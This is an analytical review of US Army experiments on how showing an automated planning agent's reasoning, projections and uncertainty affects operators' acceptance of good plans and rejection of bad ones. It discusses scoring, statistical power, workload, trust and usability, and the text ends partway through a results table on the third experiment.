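An operator who sees only Level 1 knows which vehicles each plan uses but has to work out why the agent prefers Plan A. At Level 2, the operator can read in the text box that Plan A uses the fastest aircraft and see that speed has the widest wedge in the sprocket. The operator can then compare this with the commander's message. The agent prioritized speed, but the commander now cares more about coverage, so Plan B is better.

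The Level 3 display uses a translucent speed wedge and a bullet point to show that the fog's effect on speed is uncertain. The operator knows that the fog is lifting, so this uncertainty no longer matters, and it was never the reason to reject Plan A. An operator could reject the plan because the display showed uncertainty, and the experiment would score the decision as correct even though the operator had misunderstood the situation.

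Without the commander's message about the crew, Plan A would be the right choice, and the news about the fog would strengthen the case for it. Every mission in the experiment came with two relevant messages, but Plan B was better in only three out of eight, so a relevant message alone was not a reason to override the agent.

### Scoring the choices

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The agent's recommendation was right in five missions of each block and wrong in three, a reliability of 62.5%.

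The proper use rate is the share of the five right recommendations that the participant accepted. The correct rejection rate is the share of the three wrong recommendations that the participant overrode by choosing Plan B. Overall accuracy combines them, with more weight on proper use because there are more right recommendations:

Overall accuracy = (5 × proper use rate + 3 × correct rejection rate) / 8

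The table shows the scores for several ways of working through a block.

| The operator's choices in eight missions | Proper use | Correct rejection | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A every time | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Plan A at random, five times in eight | 62.5% on average | 37.5% on average | About 53% |
| Plan B every time | 0% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Accepts all five good plans and catches one bad one | 100% | 33% | 75% |
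| Rejects two good plans and catches all three bad ones | 60% | 100% | 75% |

Accepting plans at random in proportion to the agent's reliability also does worse than accepting all of them (0.625 × 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.53, compared with 0.625). To do better than accepting everything, an operator has to reject more bad plans than good ones.

The last two operators in the table are both 75% accurate overall, but they have opposite problems. One still accepts two out of three bad plans, which is misuse, and needs a reason to be more suspicious. The other rejects two out of five good recommendations, which is disuse, and needs a reason to be less suspicious. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would not know which problem the display had to solve.

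Overall accuracy can also rise without anyone understanding the agent better. If an operator accepts recommendations at random, and a more impressive display raises their acceptance rate from 50% to 90%, their expected accuracy rises from 50% to 60% because the agent is right more often than it is wrong. Their expected proper use rises from 50% to 90%, but their expected correct rejection falls from 50% to 10%. For anyone who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, these two rates add up to 100% on average, however often they accept. A sum reliably above 100% shows that a person's trust depends on the quality of individual plans, which is the kind of calibration a transparent display is supposed to produce.

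The scoring treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, but in practice they may not be. Cha and colleagues describe Plan B as a slightly worse solution when the agent is right, so an operator who wrongly rejects Plan A may lose very little. Accepting a bad Plan A could do much more harm, for example if an aircraft searches quickly but misses people in the water. A commander might then prefer the operator who catches every bad plan, even though both operators score 75%.

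The correct rejection rate is also a coarse measure for any one person. Each block has only three wrong recommendations, so a single choice changes the rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 20 for the proper use rate. Someone who tossed a coin in every mission would get a perfect correct rejection rate one time in eight.

Group averages are steadier. Twenty people would face 60 wrong recommendations in a block, so one choice would change the group's rate by less than two percentage points. But an average can hide differences between people. A group rate of 67% could mean that everyone caught two out of three bad plans, or that two thirds of the group caught all of them and the rest caught none.

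More wrong recommendations would make the measure finer, but the agent was already wrong far more often than an armed force would probably tolerate. The researchers had a practical reason to accept this error rate, which produced nine wrong recommendations in three blocks totaling 24 missions. If the agent were right 95% of the time, a participant would need about 180 missions to see nine errors, which would take six hours at two minutes each.

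The agent's high error rate probably made participants more careful than real operators would be. Someone who has seen the agent fail several times in an hour has good reason to keep checking it, whereas people tend to become complacent when automation almost always works. The task may therefore understate how often operators would accept a bad plan from a more reliable agent. Transparency might help those operators more than it helped the participants, or less if they stop reading the explanations.

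Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether the operator adopts the agent's suggestion, from reliance, which they define by how many sources the operator consults before deciding. The two-plan task records compliance. When Plan A is right, a participant who accepts it without checking gets the same score as one who has checked it against all four messages, so the proper use rate alone would not reveal that an operator had stopped reading. Only the three missions in which Plan A is wrong can distinguish these two participants. The correct rejection rate is therefore more informative than the proper use rate, even though it rests on fewer decisions.

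## 2016: the first Army experiment adds reasoning and projection

In the first Army experiment, college students played the operator in the two-plan task at three levels of transparency. In one block of eight missions, they saw only the two plans the agent proposed (Level 1). In another, they also saw the agent's reasons (Levels 1+2). In a third, they saw the plans, the reasons and what the team counted as projection (Levels 1+2+3).

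People differ widely in speed and caution, so every student worked at every level and the researchers could compare each person's results across blocks. If one student takes 50 seconds over a mission and another takes 20, that difference would hide a 5-second effect of the display, but comparing each student's own blocks removes it. The drawback is carry-over. A student who has read the agent's reasons in one block may keep trying to work them out in the next, when the display no longer gives them. That would make Level 1 look better than it is and understate the benefit of explanations.

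For each decision, the simulation recorded whether the student accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B, and how long the decision took (the response time). After each block, the students answered questionnaires about workload, trust and usability. The team also collected an objective measure of workload.

### Accuracy

Bhaskara reports the rates of proper use and correct rejection for the two fuller displays, and the gain at each step. The Level 1 rates come from subtraction, and the other rows of the table are calculated from these rates.

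| | Level 1 | Levels 1+2 | Levels 1+2+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper use (good plans accepted) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection (bad plans overridden) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

A student who always accepted Plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. At Level 1, the students were right only about 6 percentage points more often, and they accepted almost half of the bad plans. With the full display, they accepted about one in five.

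Participants also accepted about the same share of recommendations at every transparency level, and that share was close to the agent's reliability of 62.5%. The explanations changed which recommendations they accepted. If reliance had been measured only by how often participants took the agent's advice, the display would have appeared to make almost no difference.

Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well an operator tells good plans from bad ones. It comes from signal detection theory and equals z(proper use rate) − z(misuse rate), where the misuse rate is the share of bad plans accepted and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the full display, this is 1.23 − (−0.88), or about 2.1. An operator who could not tell the plans apart would have a d′ of zero, however many plans they accepted. The values in the table come from group averages, so they are only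 a rough guide to how well a typical student did.

How useful such an operator would be depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the agent is right with probability r, the operator's accuracy is r × (proper use rate) + (1 − r) × (correct rejection rate), while blind acceptance is right with probability r. The two are equal when

r = correct rejection rate / (correct rejection rate + 1 − proper use rate)

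This gives 70% for Level 1, 84% for Levels 1+2 and 88% for the full display. If the agent is right more often than this, an operator with the students' rates would make more mistakes than someone who accepted every plan. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, students with the full display would choose correctly about 89% of the time, because they would reject too many good plans. In practice the rates would probably shift, as operators became less careful with a more reliable agent. The experiment shows that explanations improved decisions with a poor agent, but it does not establish that they would with a good one.

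The choice between two plans also makes these rates harder to interpret. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, points out that students who disliked both plans still had to pick one. A student who chose Plan B may only have thought it was less bad. The display also explained both plans, so some of the increase in correct rejections could have come from students seeing what was good about Plan B rather than what was wrong with Plan A. For a real operator, these are different skills, because an operator who can spot a flaw in a plan can do so without an alternative on the screen.

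### Which step helped more

Adding the agent's reasons produced a larger overall gain than adding Level 3. It raised proper use by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12, or 0.9 more correct choices per block of eight missions. Adding Level 3 raised proper use by 2 points and correct rejection by 14, or 0.5 more correct choices per block.

Proper use was significantly higher with either of the fuller displays than at Level 1, but the two fuller displays did not differ significantly from each other. Correct rejection rose significantly with each added level. Bhaskara concludes that reasoning alone was enough to improve proper use. That may be true, but students were already accepting 87% of the good plans, so Level 3 had little room to improve proper use further.

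Level 3 prevented slightly more acceptances of bad plans than the reasons did, but fewer rejections of good ones. Per block, the reasons prevented 0.55 rejections of good plans and 0.36 acceptances of bad ones, while Level 3 prevented 0.10 and 0.42. If accepting a bad plan does k times as much harm as rejecting a good one, Level 3 prevents more harm than the reasons only when 0.10 + 0.42k > 0.55 + 0.36k, or k > 7.5. Rounding in the published rates affects the exact threshold, but accepting a bad plan would probably have to be several times as harmful as rejecting a good one for Level 3 to be the more valuable addition.

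The researchers always added Level 3 to a plan that already had reasons, so the experiment cannot show how much Level 3 would have helped without those reasons.

### What Level 3 contained

The larger problem is that the experiment did not separate predictions from uncertainty, so it is unclear what caused the gain from Level 3. The Army team's review describes the condition as projection that included uncertainty, but the three display elements that Bhaskara lists for it all concern uncertainty. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of predictions.

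Bhaskara suggests that the uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the agent and eventually reject its advice when it was wrong. Operators also rejected slightly fewer good plans, whereas general suspicion would have led them to reject more, so the information must have helped them tell good plans from bad ones in some way.

How it did so is less obvious. The agent's mistakes came from messages it had not received, and being unsure how fog will affect a vehicle's speed has no necessary connection with a change in what the commander wants. There are a few possible explanations:

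- The uncertainty statement may have marked the gap that a message filled. A student who read that the agent was unsure about the fog, and had just read a weather report, would know that the report mattered.
- The statement may have prompted students to reread the messages, whatever it was about. A plain reminder to check the messages might then have worked as well.
- The agent may have shown more uncertainty, or a more noticeable kind, in missions where it was wrong. Students could then have learned to reject plans with faded icons without understanding why.

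In a real station, the first of these would require an agent that can identify which of its assumptions are uncertain, while the second would require only a line of text. The third would fail whenever the agent was confidently wrong, which is the most dangerous case.

### Benefits without costs

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* became influential mainly because neither response time nor workload differed significantly between the three levels. Mercado and colleagues concluded that their results supported the benefits of transparency "without additional costs".

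This was surprising because theory suggested a trade-off. Chan describes a 2007 model by Miller and Parasuraman in which competency (how often the human and the agent together decide correctly), the operator's workload and the agent's unpredictability trade off against one another. Operators can reduce their workload by leaving more to the agent, but then they know less about what it will do, and keeping track of its reasoning takes effort. If transparency makes the agent easier to predict and improves decisions without extra effort, the display must be saving the operator some work. In this experiment, students could read the agent's reasons instead of working them out.

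The amount of information displayed may also explain why the Army results differ from those of the air combat study by Helldin and colleagues, in which transparency slowed people down and raised their workload. Chan notes that Helldin's most transparent condition presented much more information than the others, and that participants thought more training would have made their decisions better and faster. The Army display added a text box, a pie chart and some fading.

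Later writers repeated the claim, sometimes more strongly than the results supported. Bhaskara first reports that studies of decision time using the Army's route-planning and multi-vehicle tasks found no evidence of an effect, but writes in the summary that transparency "does not appear to affect" response time or workload. Chan writes that both this experiment and its successor found better performance without longer response times, although the same thesis reports that participants in the successor took longer with the fullest display.

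### How large a slowdown could have gone unnoticed

A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no slowdown. They may also be compatible with a slowdown that would matter in an emergency. Whether they are depends on the number of participants and on how much the effect varies from person to person. In a comparison of two blocks by the same people, the smallest average slowdown that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

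2.8 × SD / √n

where n is the number of participants and SD is the standard deviation of their individual slowdowns. (The usual threshold of 5% for a two-sided test gives the 2.8, and small samples need slightly more.) The table gives the result for three sample sizes. The last column assumes an SD of 15 seconds, which is an illustrative figure and not a measured one.

| Participants | Smallest slowdown with an 80% chance of detection | The same in seconds, if the SD is 15 seconds |
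|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.60 SD | 9 |
| 36 | 0.48 SD | 7 |
| 60 | 0.37 SD | 5.5 |

An experiment with a few dozen students would often fail to detect a real slowdown of 5 seconds per decision, which is about 4% of a two-minute mission.

To support a claim of no slowdown, researchers can set the largest acceptable slowdown in advance and then test whether the true slowdown is smaller. If the acceptable slowdown is 5 seconds and the SD is 15 seconds, they would need about 57 participants for an 80% chance of showing this, assuming the true slowdown is zero. If it is 2 seconds, they would need about 350. No finite sample can show that the slowdown is exactly zero.

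The two-minute limit could also have hidden a slowdown. If many students used most of that time at every level, those who wanted longer to read the explanations could not have it. Response times would then be similar across levels, and the extra reading would lower accuracy instead, because some students would have to choose before they had finished.

An average over eight missions can also hide opposite effects. Suppose, as an invented example, that the explanations added 6 seconds of reading in each of the five missions in which the agent was right, but helped students find the conflict with the messages 10 seconds sooner in each of the other three. The average change would be (5 × 6 − 3 × 10) / 8 = 0 seconds. With an agent that was right 95% of the time, the same effects would slow students by an average of 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2 seconds. A result from an agent that is wrong three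 times in eight may therefore not carry over to a more accurate one. Separate response times for good and bad recommendations would show whether the explanations had opposite effects.

None of this is evidence that the students slowed down. The within-subjects design was well suited to finding a slowdown, and a large one of 20 or 30 seconds per decision would have been hard to miss unless the time limit hid it. The data fit the conclusion that any slowdown was small. But a follow-up experiment with a similar task found significantly slower responses with the fullest display, so it is safer to conclude that the slowdown was small than that there was none.

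### Workload

The workload result has the same statistical weakness, and it also relies on a combined score that can stay the same while its parts move in opposite directions. The students rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they did. Students with the full display might have found it more mentally demanding but less frustrating, and they might have felt more successful. A commander who wanted to give the operator more vehicles would care more about the mental demand than about the total.

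Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in their objective measure, which makes it less likely that the students were under more strain without noticing. Both measures could still have failed to detect a small effect, particularly since they came from the same people and the same missions.

The task may have been too easy to reveal a drawback of transparency, since the students had fewer things to attend to than they would at the full station. Chan notes that higher workload reduces a person's capacity for additional tasks. A standard way to measure this is to give people a second task, such as responding to an occasional light, and see whether they get worse at it as the main display shows more information. Bhaskara recommends studying whether time pressure or additional workload would weaken the benefits of transparency. A busy operator may, for example, skip the explanation to save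 time.

### Trust and usability

The team measured trust with a modified version of a questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Students rated items such as "the system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) for each of four system functions: gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying out actions. The researchers analysed only the ratings for analysing information and suggesting decisions, because the experiment involved only those two functions.

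Trust in the agent's analysis did not differ significantly between the levels. The researchers had expected this, because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when a recommendation was wrong. Trust in the agent's decisions was higher with the full display than at Level 1. Bhaskara reports inconsistent results for Levels 1+2, the display with reasons but no uncertainty. In the detailed results, trust at Levels 1+2 did not differ significantly from trust at either of the other levels, but in the summary, it was significantly lower than with the full display.

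The trust result is weaker than the others because the researchers analysed only the ratings that students gave after their first block. Each student had seen only one level of transparency by then, so the researchers compared three separate groups, each with about a third of the participants, instead of comparing students with themselves. The later ratings are hard to interpret, though, because by the third block a student had seen the agent fail nine times and could compare the current display with two earlier ones.

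With 36 participants, each group would have 12, as in the Air Force's comparison of human and autonomous teammates, and the experiment would be just as likely to miss anything but a very large difference. Even with 60 participants, it would need a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A typical difference in psychology is perhaps half that size. We can therefore conclude very little from the null result for trust in the agent's analysis, whether or not the researchers expected it.

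Small groups also make significant differences look larger than they are. With 12 people in each group, a difference in the sample has to be at least about 0.85 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference is smaller, only samples that exaggerate it will produce a significant result. One group of 12 may also contain a few more trusting people than another by chance.

It is also unclear whether higher trust was desirable here. The agent was wrong equally often at every transparency level, so students who rated it only on reliability would have given it the same score throughout. Across the whole experiment, students did not accept more of the agent's recommendations when the display was fuller, so the ratings and the choices seem to measure different things. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes trust as best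 calibrated with the full display, but its evidence is that students accepted good plans and rejected bad ones more often with that display. These choices came from all three blocks and are much stronger evidence than the questionnaire.

The students rated usability with the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". They rated both fuller displays as more usable than Level 1, with no significant difference between the two. They evidently preferred having more information on the display, at least up to the amount shown here, and the faded wedges and icons did not put them off.

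## 2016–2020: the second Army experiment separates projection from uncertainty

The first Army experiment did not show which part of its fullest display, Level 3, had helped students, because that level combined the agent's predictions with information about its uncertainty and consisted mostly of the latter. The Army team therefore redesigned the interface to show the two separately and ran the two-plan task again with 53 students. One condition added the agent's projected outcomes to its reasons. Another added information about the agent's uncertainty, labeled U, to both.

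### The redesigned display

The new interface moved the explanations from beside the map to a separate area below it. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, most of the explanation in that area was text and a sliding bar scale. The team also changed the appearance of the vehicles on the map to match, so that the text, scale and map presented a plan consistently.

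The scales replaced the sprocket, the first interface's pie chart, which could show that the agent gave weight to speed but not how soon the aircraft would arrive. The Army interface borrowed the Air Force team's revised graphics for comparing plans, which put the relative weights of predicted outcomes, such as time to the target, fuel consumption and sensor coverage, on one integrated graph.

In the search for the silent boat's crew, the Level 3 display would show that Plan A should reach the boat sooner but cover less of the sector than Plan B. An operator who knows that the commander now wants the whole sector covered can use that projection without working out how a preference for speed affects coverage.

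The U condition added the agent's uncertainties and assumptions, in text and graphics. In this example, the agent might be uncertain how far the current has carried the crew, and might assume they are still close to the boat. An operator with a recent report from a patrol boat could check that assumption.

### Flash tests and a focus group

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, also evaluated the new interface's usability with flash testing, a focus group and an experiment. In flash testing, people see a screen for a few seconds and then report what they noticed.

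The experiment was the only one of the three methods suited to measuring decisions. A flash test can show that nobody notices the scale, or that people look at the map first and never get to the text, but not whether people who notice the scale will make better decisions with it. A focus group can reveal that people misread a label, but its members may also praise features they would ignore under pressure.

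Usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, but operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. Because of that greater reliance, their lower ratings don't mean that they had given up on the display and gone back to reading only the basic plan.

### What the 53 students did

The task was almost the same as before, with three blocks of eight missions, one at each level of transparency, and an agent that was wrong just as often. The researchers had 1,272 choices to analyse, 477 of them from missions where the agent was wrong.

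The conditions were Levels 1+2, Levels 1+2+3, and Levels 1+2+3+U. No block used Level 1 alone, so every student had the agent's reasons throughout. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* calls the experiment a replication of the first, but without a Level 1 condition, this experiment could not retest the first one's largest gain, which came from adding reasons to the bare plan.

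The total number of correct choices differed significantly between the conditions, F(2,104) = 10.31, with a partial eta squared of .17. The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation that remains after removing each student's own average. If the display had made no difference, an F this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. The partial eta squared means that the display accounted for about 17% of the variance left after removing stable differences between students, which is not the same as a 17% rise in accuracy.

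The F value gives a rough estimate of the gain in correct choices. If the unexplained variation came only from chance in individual missions, its standard deviation would be about 1.1 correct choices per block. With 53 students, an F of 10.31 would then correspond to a gap of 0.8 to 1.0 correct choices, or 10 to 12 percentage points, between the worst and best conditions. The gap would be larger if students also differed in how much the display helped them, and smaller if some missions were so easy that almost everyone got them right.

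The rates of proper use and correct rejection were both highest when the display included uncertainty. Students did significantly better with either of the fuller displays than with reasons alone (Levels 1+2), but the team reported no significant advantage from adding uncertainty to a display that already had projection. One of the team's early accounts concluded that the effect of adding uncertainty needed more research. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing more than the agent's reasons, but weaker evidence for including uncertainty.

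| Measure | Display with the highest value |
|---|---|
| Proper use and correct rejection | Levels 1+2+3+U |
| Response time | Levels 1+2+3+U (slowest) |
| Perceived workload | No significant difference |
| Trust in the agent's analysis of information | Levels 1+2+3+U |
| Trust in the agent's suggestions | Levels 1+2+3 |
| Usability | Levels 1+2+3 (lowest with U) |

### Slower decisions without more felt effort

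Students took significantly longer to choose with the fullest display than with Levels 1+2. In the journal article on the experiment, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) call the delay a small drawback and attribute it to the extra information students had to process.

The slowdown was a few seconds per decision. Assuming four seconds for illustration, a block of eight missions took 32 seconds longer and produced roughly one more correct choice. An operator calling plays at the pace of the Air Force's twelve-vehicle trial, about 24 an hour, would lose about a minute and a half per hour. That seems worthwhile for planning patrols. It might not be if all the decisions that matter arrive within the same two minutes, since each delay would also postpone the next decision.

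It isn't clear how much of the delay came from the uncertainty information. The significant difference was between the first condition and the third, which added both projections and uncertainty, so reading the projections may have taken some of the extra time.

The first experiment found no significant slowdown, possibly because its baseline showed students only the plan, so the agent's reasons could save them about as much time as they took to read. The second experiment's baseline already included the reasons. Adding projections and uncertainty gave participants more to read and may have saved them less thinking. The larger number of participants and the new layout could also explain the difference.

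Perceived workload did not differ significantly between the conditions, F(2,104) = .86, p ≈ .43. The conditions accounted for less than 2% of the variance left after removing differences between students. With 53 students, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 0.38 standard deviations between two conditions, so it could have missed a smaller one.

A related Army study, in which the RoboLeader agent recommended route changes for a convoy, gives a reason to be careful with workload questionnaires. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that psychophysical measures of workload disagreed with the overall NASA-TLX score. The individual NASA-TLX scales were more informative. Satisfaction with performance was highest with a moderate amount of explanation, and ambiguous information in the fullest version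 increased effort. The students in the second IMPACT experiment, who spent longer on the fullest display, may therefore also have worked harder on it than their overall ratings suggest.

### Better trust measurements

The team analysed how trust developed over all the blocks, whereas the first experiment used only the ratings from the first block. The team also controlled for students' existing implicit attitudes to automation, since people may be inclined to trust or distrust machines without being aware of it.

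The questionnaire again measured trust in the agent's ability to analyse information separately from trust in its ability to suggest decisions. Trust in the analysis was highest with the fullest display. Trust in the suggestions was highest with Levels 1+2+3 and declined when the display also included uncertainty.

The team's publications describe the effect on trust differently, depending on which rating they report. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* mentions only that trust in the agent's analysis increased with transparency. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, summarise two of the laboratory's studies and conclude that trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and did not rise further when uncertainty information was added.

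A plateau is the safer conclusion about the suggestions, because the drop after the peak in the averages may not be significant. The laboratory found a similar pattern with the Autonomous Squad Member, a small simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot through its display, which had four versions ranging from Level 1 alone to Levels 1+2+3+U. Trust was highest with Levels 1+2+3 and declined slightly, but not significantly, when the display also showed uncertainty. Showing uncertainty also did not improve participants' understanding of the robot's reasons or their ability to predict what it would do next.

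That study measured what people knew about the robot, whereas the IMPACT experiment measured whether they chose the right plan. Uncertainty information could improve plan choices without improving that knowledge, because it can help an operator decide which of the agent's messages to check.

### Why the most accurate display was the least usable

Students made their best decisions with the fullest display, but they rated it least usable. It had the most to read and they took longest with it, so they may have resented the extra material.

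One version of the RoboLeader agent gave a reason for a route change, such as dense fog ahead. A fuller version also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. The age is relevant in principle, since the fog may have lifted, but participants could not easily tell how to use it. When they had little other information about the route, the reason alone reduced complacency and improved their choices. Adding the age removed the benefit, and they did about as badly as people who got no reason. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, conclude that succinct explanations help and superfluous information hurts.

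The IMPACT students were most accurate when the display showed uncertainty, which suggests that clutter did not make them miss anything important. Clutter could still have slowed them down or made them like the display less. The experiment gave them only one decision at a time, so they could read everything. At the full station, with chat messages arriving and a dozen vehicles to watch, an operator might skip the same text or read it and neglect something else.

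Another possible cause is the format in which the team showed uncertainty. To use a statement that the agent cannot determine one thing and assumes another, the operator has to find a message that bears on the assumption, judge whether it contradicts the assumption, and then judge whether the plan depends on the assumption. A graphic might be quicker to read, but would not necessarily identify the assumption. The team suggested that intuitive graphics might be more usable and take less time than text, and that percentages ("80% probable") could produce quite different reactions from a vaguer graphic. The experiment presented text and graphics together, so it could not test either idea.

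The Autonomous Squad Member showed uncertainty purely graphically, as an aura around the icons for things the robot had perceived. The aura didn't raise workload or significantly lower trust, but it didn't help either. This is weak evidence about formats, because the task was different, but it suggests that making uncertainty easy to see isn't enough to make it useful.

Finally, students may have trusted the suggestions less for a good reason. An agent that reports that its estimate of the current is a guess gives the operator reason to doubt a plan that depends on the current, but also to trust the agent's analysis. This reading predicts the ratings, in which trust in the analysis was higher but trust in the suggestions was not. Clutter or an awkward format would more naturally lower both.

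But the agent was no less reliable in the U condition, so a general loss of trust in its suggestions would not have been justified. The students' choices suggest that they mostly doubted the plans that deserved it, since those with the fullest display accepted more of the good plans. A general loss of trust would have led them to reject good plans too.

Doubt about the agent doesn't explain the usability ratings, because someone can find a display usable and still distrust the plan on it. Clutter or format probably lowered usability, and at least some of the trust result reflects an appropriate response to the agent's admissions of uncertainty. Trust in the suggestions and usability peaked at the same transparency level, which the team took as evidence that usability affects trust. Lower trust could also have reduced the usability ratings, if students who were less sure of the agent's advice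 blamed the interface.

Two more conditions could separate these interpretations. One would add uncertainty to the agent's reasons without projections, to test whether uncertainty helps on its own and whether it is tiring to read on a display with less information. The other would show the same uncertainty in a different format. If the new format restored usability but did not change trust in the suggestions, then the original format had made the display harder to use, and operators doubted the advice itself.

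### Several accounts of one experiment

At least six publications from 2016 to 2020 describe or draw on this experiment, so they do not independently confirm one another. They disagree on two points that affect what the experiment shows.

The abstract of the 2020 article by Stowers and colleagues describes condition 1 as basic information (a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes), condition 2 as basic information and reasoning, and condition 3 as basic information, reasoning and uncertainty. This looks like the first Army experiment, but the abstract also reports longer response times with more transparency, which the second experiment found and the first did not. Earlier reports of the second experiment consistently describe all three displays as including reasons, and the second as adding projection.

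The new graphics probably explain the discrepancy. A scale that shows the weight of each predicted outcome is partly a projection (the plan will take this long) and partly a reason (the agent chose the plan because it takes this long), so either label could fit the middle display. If this is right, the 2020 article describes the same three displays but counts the predicted outcomes as part of the agent's reasoning and any explanation in the first display as basic information.

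Both sets of labels put uncertainty only in the third condition, so the finding about uncertainty is the same under either. The labels do affect what the gain from the first display to the second means. If the 2020 labels are literally correct, students in the first condition saw no reasons, and the gain repeats the first experiment's finding that reasons help. If the earlier labels are correct, the gain shows that projections help people who already have the reasons. Because the experiment's reports describe the middle condition differently, it can't be said to have isolated the value of projection. My explanation for the slower responses, that students had the reasons from the start, also depends on the earlier labels.

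The team's accounts also differ on the two kinds of correct choice, proper use and correct rejection. One reports that both were significantly higher with the fullest display than with Levels 1+2. Another, a paper for a NATO audience, reports a separate significant effect only for proper use.

Both accounts can be correct if they rely on different tests. An overall test checks for any difference among the three conditions, while a comparison of the first with the third tests only the widest gap. If the rate rises evenly from one condition to the next, the comparison of the extremes is significant once the overall F reaches about 2.0, but the overall test needs an F of about 3.1. A real but modest improvement in correct rejection could easily produce an overall F between those values.

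Correct rejection is also harder to measure, because it is calculated from fewer missions. Suppose students caught about three quarters of the bad plans and accepted about 85% of the good ones. If chance were the only source of variation, a study of 53 students would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 14 percentage points in correct rejection, compared with about 9 points in proper use. So the NATO paper's result doesn't show that correct rejection stayed the same.

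### What this means for calibration

The laboratory's summaries present better calibration as established. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues, 2017), which covers both IMPACT and the Autonomous Squad Member, states that performance and the effectiveness of trust calibration rose with transparency. A short 2016 paper with the same title makes the same claim. The abstract of the 2020 article reports better calibration in the high-transparency conditions.

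The claim would be strongest if both proper use and correct rejection rose, because proper use alone could rise if operators became more willing to accept whatever the agent proposed.

The first experiment's figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. With Levels 1+2, its students chose correctly 80% of the time. On the signal detection model, that is about the highest score people with their ability to tell good plans from bad ones can reach by changing how willing they are to accept a plan. If the students in the second experiment started from a similar position, their gain of nearly one correct choice in eight must have come mostly from telling the plans apart better.

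Judging by the same figures, correct rejection probably rose as well. Someone who already accepts 87% of the good plans, as those students did, can gain at most 0.65 correct choices per block by accepting the rest, less than the estimated gain of 0.8 to 1.0. The difference is small, and the argument fails if the students in the second experiment started with a lower rate of proper use.

Students appear to have distinguished good plans from bad ones better with the fuller displays, though the improvement seems clearer for accepting good plans than for catching bad ones. If catching bad plans matters more to a commander, the evidence for the display's main benefit is less certain.

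The broader claims about the programme are stronger than the data support. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) says that operators' performance consistently improved across studies as agents became more transparent, and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. The RoboLeader convoy study contradicts both claims. Its fullest explanation led to worse choices than a shorter one, and participants reported more trust in the agent in the two conditions where they did worse and were more complacent.

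There was also little outside work to check these claims against. Bhaskara's review for DST Group counted five studies that had varied the level of transparency, all by members of the Army programme.

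## 2017–2023: the third Army experiment has the agent praise or criticise

Each mission in the first two Army experiments ended when the operator chose a plan, so later events could not make a good choice bad. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, call this a limitation of the research on the SAT model, because every trial was "a frozen slice of time". In their example, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule just as the surveillance becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to timeliness, or suggest sending an aircraft instead and let the agent work out the consequences.

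Wohleber, Stowers, Chen and Barnes included a simple version of this in the third experiment. After the operator chose a plan, the situation changed and the agent commented on the choice. The team varied how much explanation the display included and whether the comment was favourable.

### The update step

Participants first chose between two plans, as in the earlier experiments. An update then arrived, and the agent pointed out either a requirement that was met (the complimentary agent) or one that was not (the critical agent). Participants then kept their plan or changed it.

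In an invented example, the operator has sent the fastest aircraft alone to look for the crew of the silent boat, then gets an update that the current has strengthened, so the crew may have drifted further. A complimentary agent might point out that the aircraft will still arrive before dark, while a critical agent might point out that it can't cover the larger sector. The operator hears only one of these remarks, though both can be true of the same plan.

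One display showed the plan and the agent's reasons (Levels 1+2), and the other added projected outcomes and uncertainty (Levels 1+2+3+U). Combining the two displays with the two kinds of remark gave four groups. The experiment left out the second experiment's middle display, which had projections but no uncertainty, so any effect of the fuller display could come from either addition.

The researchers had reasons to expect the tone of the remark to matter. Barnes and colleagues mention a proposal by Parasuraman and Miller that software should follow human etiquette so that people will see it as trustworthy. Criticism can threaten a person's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves they want others to accept, so a polite agent might avoid criticising. Barnes and colleagues doubt that making an agent more human-like has a lasting benefit, and expect its reliability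 and the operator's insight into its reasoning to matter more.

### What the team found

The team published the experiment several times. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, gave a first account at an engineering conference. A later paper for a NATO audience reported these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
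| Task performance | No difference between the conditions |
| Agreement with the critical agent | Higher with Levels 1+2 than with the fullest display |
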